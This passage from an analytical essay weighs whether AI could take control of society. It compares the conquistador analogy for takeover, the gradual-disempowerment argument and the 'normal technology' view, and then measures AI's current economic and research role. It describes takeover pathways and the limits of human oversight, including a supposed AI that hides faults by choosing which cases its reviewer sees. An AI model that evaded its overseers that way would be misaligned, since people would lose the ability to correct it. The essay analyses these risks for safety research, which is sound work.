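The Spanish conquests in the Americas fit the claim more closely, because control did pass to a newcomer. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses these cases to dispute a common argument that a new AI would start with so few resources that it would need godlike powers to overcome the rest of the world. He says the Spaniards' advantages were far from godlike. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many of them exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour.

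Kokotajlo argues that conquest is largely diplomacy. A newcomer wins a battle, gains allies, uses them to win a bigger one, and eventually persuades people that it makes more sense to obey the newcomer than anyone else. He says local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. One reply to his talk adds that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and looking for allies against the strongest local power, and that the Spaniards left most local rulers in place at first. The people of Tlaxcala had their own reasons to want Tenochtitlan defeated, and Cortés could not have taken the city without the many soldiers they supplied.

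Disease is the main rival explanation. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many of the defenders, including their ruler, Cuitláhuac. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor before Pizarro's campaign, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Before reading further, Kokotajlo guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of troops and starting that war. Disease would still be an important cause in that case, because an empire that has lost its ruler and much of its army is easier to divide.

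In Kokotajlo's third case, disease did not help the newcomers. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, against opponents with similar weapons. This shows that a small force can win without an epidemic. But Albuquerque took ports and islands and left the great inland states of India standing, so he gained less than the newcomers in the two cases with epidemics.

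The successes are also better known than the failures. Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive. The records are unreliable too. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and treated the local people as exotic and childlike. Such writers had little reason to give local allies their share of the credit.

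The comparison identifies a plausible shared cause: a divided society gives a newcomer people to ally with. Human societies are divided now, and rival companies and states already compete to use AI against one another. Unlike the comparison between humans and other species, this one requires no great difference in intelligence. It remains to be shown that AI systems would seek allies for purposes of their own. Cortés arrived with his own ambitions and fought the soldiers his own governor sent to arrest him, whereas AI systems begin under the control of the people they would have to overthrow. On the other hand, AI systems can be copied and are already inside many institutions, while Cortés could not copy himself and had to cross an ocean to reach the institutions he took over.

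### Choosing a comparison

The past contains so many cases that people can usually find one that suits what they already think. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags (2026)* uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that governments should regulate AI. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* also draws on the history of technology, but concludes that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects cases in which a stronger newcomer remade its surroundings, to support the view that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Such a collection can show that these things happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the newcomers who failed.

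The choice of comparison often matters more than any fact about AI. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that opposes strict regulation, acknowledges that if AI is unlike every earlier technology, two centuries without lasting mass unemployment are much less reassuring. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes further and argues that the best-known disputes about AI's future are at bottom philosophical disagreements about technological change, more than disagreements about the technology. That describes many of the disputes well, but some comparisons are still better than others, because people can check facts such as whether a tractor cost less than a horse or whether a hospital has changed its procedures.

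Makrehchi combines several comparisons, likening AI to nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and earlier computing in how it spreads. He also notes where they fail. For example, nuclear weapons require rare materials, while anyone can copy a released AI model cheaply. This approach is sensible as long as each comparison is used to answer a different question, because otherwise whatever happens will match one of the three.

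He also argues that history contains no true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed even the most disruptive changes into new institutions. His examples include the exchange of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. But those states were mostly European, and the Aztec state did not survive to adapt. Whether the exchange was a manageable transition or the end of a civilisation depends on whose institutions one follows, and that difference is what matters for a claim about who dominates.

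Makrehchi also proposes five tests that measure AI directly, which avoids having to choose a precedent:

- whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform;
- whether AI systems substantially improve their own training or use without human oversight;
- whether audits, safety tests and incident reports still reduce harm;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
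- whether labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years, or whether change overwhelms them within months.

He designed these tests to tell steady progress from a sudden break, but the transition claim can be true without one. The test of audits and incident reports is the most relevant to control, because it checks whether people can still find out what the machines are doing and stop them.

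## A gradual transfer of decisions, or an ordinary technology

Vinge expected people to lose control soon after someone built a superhuman machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could instead lose it gradually, through many small improvements in AI systems that each do what their owners ask. Kulveit and colleagues give no date and think people can still prevent this, but they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

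Most AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also call an economy, culture or state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument begins with the observation that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. In a rich country, anyone with a job can buy a coffee on the way to work, because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. Customers can pay because other people want what they produce. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers for over a century, so people are on both sides of most transactions.

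People also steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter more. A government that relies on taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough people educated and willing to cooperate, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because customs and beliefs could spread only through people, and those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises this point and observes that the limit kept people economically productive, and therefore alive.

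This premise is hard to test because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has seen a society that does not need people. The nearest cases are rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found a large oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still needed people to run its schools, army and oil platforms, so it does not show what a state would do if it needed almost nobody.

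Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the argument. They do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need, at least while most other voters expect to grow old.

### Why competition favours delegation

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, unlike a calculator, could eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including deciding when a problem requires arithmetic. The rest of their argument depends on this premise, which economists dispute when they compare workers with horses.

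If it holds, firms will be under pressure to delegate to AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such costs apply to AI. States face similar pressure from rivals, and some rulers will like AI officials that never take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

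Expectations about AI add to the pressure to use it. A student who thinks that software will soon read X-rays may not train as a radiologist, and a hospital that thinks so may not pay for the training. A few years later, the hospital has to buy the software because it cannot find a radiologist. This is plausible, but it does not always happen. About ten years ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they are enthusiastic users of AI.

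AI would also worsen existing faults in institutions. Social media companies already test which posts keep people scrolling, whether or not it benefits them. More capable systems could find ways to exploit people's weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. A healthy institution can correct a faulty one, as when a government regulates a market, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Firms that gain by replacing people could do the same.

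Even a successful correction can move the problem from one part of society to another. Suppose AI does most of the work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then live without jobs, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them.

The tobacco example only partly supports the argument. Smoking has fallen steeply in many rich countries since doctors, courts and governments turned against it, so other institutions did correct the industry, though it took them decades. They relied on scientists, jurors and voters whom the companies could not replace. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that correction becomes less likely if machines take over those people's roles too.

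### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is relative if people's share of influence shrinks but they remain well off. It is absolute if they also struggle to meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or state payments, but most investment and production serves AI operations | Machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
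| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche, while AI makes or selects most of what people see | Ideas spread among machines in forms that people cannot follow or that harm them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but AI systems draft and apply most of the law | A government that no longer needs people treats them as a nuisance or a threat |

Relative disempowerment could look like success. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of spending falls from 100 to 5 per cent. People can then spend five times as much as before, although 95 per cent of production serves other purposes. But if demand from machines has made land ten times as expensive, they can afford only half as much of it, and could have trouble finding somewhere to live even though they can buy more films and medicines.

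Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Early prosperity would not be a reliable sign of safety either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but then collapse before machines can do everything. The scenario was inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

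The paper also suggests that absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that humans will lose control by default, even if engineers succeed in making AI obey its users, and would probably not survive for long afterwards. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction, most probably starting in the 2030s. The argument itself does not support that probability or date. A small human share of a vast economy could still feed everyone, so extinction would also require that nobody reserved enough land and energy for people.

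### A manager with fifty decisions a day

The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability or a hostile machine. For example, a manager at an insurance company might have time to review 50 decisions a day, which at first is every decision the company makes. The company then buys an AI system that settles claims faster. Customers like it, and the business grows until the system makes 5,000 decisions a day. The manager still reviews 50, which is now 1 per cent. If the number of decisions doubles every year, this growth takes less than seven years.

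Nobody decided to give up control, and the manager may not notice that anything has changed. Suppose the error rate stays at 2 per cent. At first there are 50 decisions a day, and she checks them all and finds the one mistake. By the end there are 5,000 decisions a day, including 100 mistakes, and she checks a random sample of 50. For the same amount of work, she still finds one mistake a day on average, but she now misses about 99.

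The company could hire a hundred managers and go back to reviewing everything, but a rival that employs only one can charge less. The rival's choice need not be reckless, since every customer pays less and most claims are settled correctly.

The manager could review a smaller share of decisions and still have control, if control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. After a month of checking random samples, she would have a fair estimate of the error rate, and she could stop the system if the rate rose. Rare faults are harder to detect. A fault that affected one in 10,000 decisions would occur every other day, but she would see it about once in 200 working days. If the system chose which cases to show her, she might never see it.

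Finding a fault may not be enough to get it fixed. A reader commenting on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that organisations sometimes fail to act on problems their reviewers correctly identified, because they fear liability or respond too slowly.

### Whether people could keep their influence

People who lost their jobs to machines might still own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live on income from capital, but doubt that owning it would preserve their power. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who observes that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the wrong assets does not protect an owner's power, so it is less worrying for someone who owns shares in the AI companies.

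Even those shareholders could lose influence if they spent part of their income. Suppose two funds of equal size both earn 20 per cent a year. The owners of one spend a quarter of the earnings, while the owners of the other reinvest everything. After 50 years, the first fund has grown more than a thousandfold, but its share of their combined value has fallen from a half to about a tenth. Its owners are much richer but have far less influence, even though nobody has taken their property.

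This would transfer power to machines only if no human could claim the second fund. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect come to own themselves, and they list limits on AI ownership as a possible remedy.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect that elections might continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and even explain existing law. Protest would be less effective too if a government could predict it and no longer needed the protesters' work.

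Yet obedient machines could also protect democracy. Armies have overthrown many elected governments, and an automated army that reliably followed the constitution would never do so. But the same army would be just as useful to a president who rewrote its instructions. Whether votes still mattered would depend heavily on who could change those instructions and whether anyone else could check them.

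Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, or tax AI and use the money to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. The more such a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that refuse it may grow richer than those that adopt it. Countries do sometimes resist this kind of pressure. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 although the trade was profitable, and then used its navy for decades to suppress other countries' slave trades. It could do so partly because no rival had a comparable navy, and perhaps no country will have a similar advantage in AI.

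An organisation can also give delegated work back to people, as Klarna did, but only while it can still find people who know how to do it. Delegation is therefore easiest to reverse early, when the reasons to reverse it may still be weak.

Finally, people may prefer human decision-makers. This preference matters most when the person affected can choose. Patients often choose their doctors, and many would pay more to see a human. Job applicants do not choose who reads their applications, and defendants do not choose their judges, so their preferences would count only through laws or elections. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the preference to weaken, because AI can offer more patience and affection than most people get from others. They note that some people already want to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI.

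### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so they expect AI to transform society. But they think people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

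"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument on a distinction between capability, which is what an AI system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. The paper accepts that capability may keep growing indefinitely but denies that power must grow with it. Modern people can alter the climate, although their brains are much like those of their distant ancestors, because they have better knowledge and tools. The paper treats AI as another such tool, so it holds that the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

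Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few real-world tasks are like this, because speed seldom matters as much and many outcomes are too random for anyone to predict well. If more tasks turned out to be like chess, people would still operate the computer but would have little to add to its decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, and expect safety concerns to slow it most where mistakes could do serious harm. Their example is a hospital program meant to detect sepsis. It looked accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting an infection. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

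Narayanan's more recent work on reliability helps explain why businesses hesitate. An AI agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks might always succeed at the same ones, which a firm can then safely give it. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan and his team measured reliability separately from accuracy in models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

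### Control without checking every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the insurance manager's original method would fail. If a person has to approve every decision, they write, that person will become a "rubber stamp" or competitors will adopt something less safe. They do not conclude that people must lose control, because engineers have many other ways to keep it. The manager could borrow several of them:

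- limit the system's access to the money and records that each claim requires;
- stop all payments automatically if their total passes a set amount in an hour;
- have the system refer unusual claims to a person;
- let customers appeal within a month, and make every decision reversible until then;
- pay outside auditors to test the system with claims whose correct outcome they know.

These measures cover much of what a 1 per cent sample would miss, and they would also work against an AI system that went wrong in unexpected ways. Someone still has to decide what counts as unusual and how much money is too much. Narayanan and Kapoor think such decisions will make up a growing share of human work. Factory workers now program and monitor machines that do what they once did by hand, and office workers may likewise come to specify what AI should do and check that it has done it.

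In his 2026 talk, Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that lifts for them. His evidence comes from software engineering. He says writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. AI has made that part much faster, but engineers still have to find out what customers need and take responsibility for the result. He expects people to keep checking systems for longer than they keep building them, because AI is best at tasks with answers that a computer can verify, and a computer can't verify whether a system is useful or what it ought to do.

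Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always rewards carelessness. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulation helped here, because officials could withdraw a company's licence.

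They admit that social media turned out differently. A car crash can quickly ruin a company's reputation, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so neither customers nor regulators punished the companies responsible.

Gradual disempowerment would be much more like social media. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI gets the savings. The state needs its citizens very slightly less as a result, but that effect is spread across the whole country, and no customer can trace a weaker parliament to one company's decision. Insurers can therefore lose business for using an AI system that pays the wrong claims without being discouraged from delegating to one that pays the right claims.

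### The limit of the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast extends to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and exclude military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study.

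Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In 2026 Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He doubted that self-improvement in a laboratory would be enough, because a new medicine, for example, would still need years of human trials.

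The limit matters because the two accounts may partly describe different periods, so both could be right. Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about what happens once AI can replace people at nearly everything, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long period before that, in which people still have something to add. The exclusion of military AI also matters because military rivalry is one of the strongest pressures to delegate in the disempowerment argument, and soldiers who may refuse orders are one of the main checks on a government.

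### What slow adoption leaves open

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six parts of the essay, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without making it share their aims. These two claims need separate answers, because people could still lose control if AI took forty years to spread and then made most decisions. Gradual disempowerment is easier to imagine over forty years than over two, because a slow change gives people fewer occasions to object.

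Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Their argument about adoption therefore cannot support their conclusion about control. That conclusion has to rest on the engineering methods and on people's willingness to use them.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson published *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks it poses abnormal dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. But they want governments to strengthen society's defences rather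 than restrict AI companies, because restrictions burden people who have done no harm and are hard to enforce when rivals can match a new model within months.

That exchange is more about people misusing AI than about machines taking over decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the transition claim. It asks what will be left for human brains once machines can replace them as engines replaced muscles. It also notes that Narayanan expects AI to take over even most of the decisions made by Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple.

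Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people will supervise AI systems, but this arrangement may not last. Their own list of control methods includes AI systems that judge whether proposed actions are safe, and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones. A firm that can automate the checking has the same reason to do so as it had to automate the work. Fewer and fewer people might then oversee the AI supervisors, until one person nominally controls a system that nobody understands. Narayanan replies that judgment resists automation, but this is true of present systems and could become out of date.

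*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. People may well want that, but it is not evidence for or against the essay's claims.

### Where the forecasts differ

By 2026 the two sides had come closer on what to fear, and in his talk Narayanan described nearly the same dangers as Kulveit and colleagues. He said that companies owned and run by AI would be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned, because of what they would do to human dignity and democratic government. He warned that researchers who let AI review scientific papers would hand it control over the direction of science. He also said that in his own work, using AI for a task he has not mastered erodes what little skill he has, so that he needs AI even more the next time.

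They still disagree about whether people can refuse to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist delegation to lose out to those who accept it. Narayanan thinks policy and politics can prevent such companies, though he calls the work hard and the result uncertain.

| Question | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to human work? | Its share of income gradually falls towards zero | More and more of it consists of specifying and supervising what AI does |
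| How do firms with close human control fare? | They lose to firms that delegate more | They often do better, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes |
| Do rules on human oversight last? | Mostly as stopgaps that firms and countries try to evade | Yes, if each industry has suitable rules, as aviation does |
| How well does AI influence people? | It may find and exploit psychological weaknesses better than any earlier technology | It will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests |

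The last of these, about persuasion, is the easiest to test, but the test must measure whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which AI persuaded people to give money to charity would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, since people often do that willingly. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections. Testing these predictions would not settle who controls society, because an AI system with no special skill at persuasion could still gain influence if institutions kept handing it decisions.

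The prediction about work will take longer to test, because under both accounts, wages and the number of supervisory jobs could rise at first. The prediction about competition could distinguish between the accounts sooner. Researchers could compare insurers that sell similar policies under the same laws, and see whether those that check their AI closely lose customers to cheaper rivals that do not.

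## How much machines now do, decide and control

Energy analysts, statisticians and AI developers already publish figures that bear on each sense of dominance. Machines still use a small share of the world's electricity and earn a smaller share of its income. In at least one AI company, machines write most of the code and lead some of the research, while people choose what to work on. The evidence about control is the thinnest, because most of it comes from accidents and companies' own disclosures.

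### Electricity

Electricity use is the easiest of machines' physical impacts to measure. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres' share rose to 1.7 per cent (485 ÷ 28,600). Their use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while world use grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

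These are estimates, because nobody meters all the world's data centres. The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers sell each year, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian account of the agency's latest annual outlook. The agency also uses satellite images to track the construction of 93 large data centres designed for AI. Neither sales figures nor satellite images show how heavily the servers are used or what they run.

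Much of this electricity has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also stream films and keep banks' accounts. The 93 purpose-built AI sites had a potential capacity of 17 gigawatts in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is 14 per cent of the roughly 120 gigawatts for all data centres. AI's share of the electricity is probably larger, because ordinary data centres run AI too. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, and Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* gives the increase as about 350 TWh a year. This implies that they used about 175 TWh in 2025, or 0.6 per cent of the world's electricity, though the estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from two IEA publications.

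Electricity use is also a poor guide to how much work the machines do. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025, but the energy needed for each task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to Enlit World, a trade publication. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the machines would have completed about fifteen times as many (1.5 × 10). People have moved on to more demanding tasks, so the real number is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

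Some places are affected much more than the national average. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies plan more data-centre capacity than the local grids can currently supply at peak demand, even if those grids supplied nothing else. Many of these projects will wait years for a connection, and some will never get one. Developers who plan to burn gas on site instead are waiting for turbines. For now, machines' physical growth depends on grid operators, turbine makers and governments, any of whom can slow it.

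In any case, air conditioners and fans use several times as much electricity as data centres without being in charge of anything.

### Revenue

The nearest thing to a measure of machines' share of output is what customers pay the companies that develop AI. The latest figures for the two biggest sellers are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that annual recurring revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was near 70 billion dollars. Reuters had reported in August that annualised revenue at its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, passed 65 billion by the end of July. Both are run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year, so neither company had yet earned that much in twelve months. World output is roughly 120 trillion dollars a year at current prices:

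(70 billion + 65 billion) ÷ 120,000 billion ≈ 0.11 per cent

Even if all other AI developers together earned as much again, the combined revenue would equal only about 0.2 per cent of gross world product. This slightly overstates AI developers' share, because gross world product counts only the value that each firm adds, and AI developers spend much of their revenue on chips and computing from other firms.

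The figure also understates AI's share of the work. Suppose a firm used to pay people a million dollars for work that a program now does for 10,000 dollars. The program does all of the work, but the AI revenue is only 1 per cent of what the firm used to spend. If AI keeps getting cheaper, its share of the work could rise for years while its share of spending hardly moves.

The imaginary sector that doubled every year and overtook the rest of the economy in just over ten years also started with a 0.1 per cent share. Its customers kept paying the same price per unit, which buyers of AI do not. Still, AI's small share today is weak evidence that its share will stay small. Investors are betting that it will grow, and put 565 billion dollars into data centres in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. That is about 0.5 per cent of world output, and several times what the two developers were earning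 even in the following year.

Machines themselves still receive none of this money.

### Firms and workers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. In July 2026, 22 per cent said they did, up from 18 per cent on the same question eight months earlier. The survey counts a bakery that asks a chatbot to write its adverts the same as a bank that lets software approve loans. It shows how widely AI has spread, but not how much work firms have given it. It can also undercount AI use, because staff may use it without telling anyone.

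Employment figures come closer to showing whether machines are taking over work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find the same gap across the workforce, and the title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Wu (September 2026) found no spike in unemployment among graduates.

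These findings are compatible. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 graduates would once have gone into exposed occupations such as programming, and only 81 now do. If the other 19 find different jobs or stay at university, unemployment does not change. Even if none of them found work, graduate unemployment would rise by just 1.9 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a bad year for hiring. It is harder to say how much of the gap AI caused. Technology firms also hired unusually many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

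If AI did cause the gap, it matters more for control than for output. Young programmers produce a small part of what their firms sell, but some of them would have become the senior engineers who check the machines' work. Employers that stop training beginners could later run short of these engineers, just as the hospital ran short of radiologists.

### Writing the code and choosing the goal

AI companies have given more of their own work to AI than most other firms have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That month, Anthropic released a version of Claude that edits and runs code by itself. The company uses software to trace each merged line to its author, and counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude. Other automatic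 tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than 20 per cent. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but that includes experiments and throwaway scripts.

Counting lines gives a routine test the same weight as a crucial security check. Anthropic's other headline figure is that the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company acknowledges that this figure has the same limitation and says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

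Few software teams are likely to have gone as far as Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's coding tool makes 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That is 4.5 per cent of all public commits there, but only about 1 per cent of the roughly 275 million commits GitHub handles each week in total. Other companies' tools would add to this share, and the figures leave out code that programmers paste in from a chatbot.

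Machines have a much smaller share in deciding what code is for than in writing it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

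Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where a system would have to notice a problem, devise, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human help.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, describes how Anthropic built it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July, including messages between staff, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was therefore assessing its own contribution, and a bias in its own favour would raise the figure, though that bias would have to have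 grown a great deal since February to explain the whole increase.

Even a perfect index of this kind would count tasks without weighting them by importance. In Chin and colleagues' terms, choosing which model to build next is strategic, while most of the 15,000 tasks are operational. Claude could lead 90 per cent of tasks while people still made every decision that set the company's direction, or lead only 5 per cent and have a great deal of influence because those tasks included choosing what to build.

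Anthropic's experiments show the same division between carrying out a task and choosing it. In one, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

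Anthropic also tested models' judgment. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a lab let the model make every decision and the two situations were equally common, the judge would prefer the model's choice about 42 per cent of the time. The figure would be lower if researchers chose well more often than not, as they presumably do.

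OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026. The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities".

The replacement test for mixed decisions shows fairly clearly that Anthropic's managers, rather than Claude, decide what the company builds. If Anthropic swapped Claude for an equally capable rival model, almost every line of code would differ, but the company would still be building what its managers had chosen. Replacing the managers might change what it builds. The test would give a different result if managers began to choose projects mainly from options that the model had written and ranked.

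### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Almost everything known about AI's role in building AI comes from the companies that build it. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More computing power did not explain the change. People remained in control of the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

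The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

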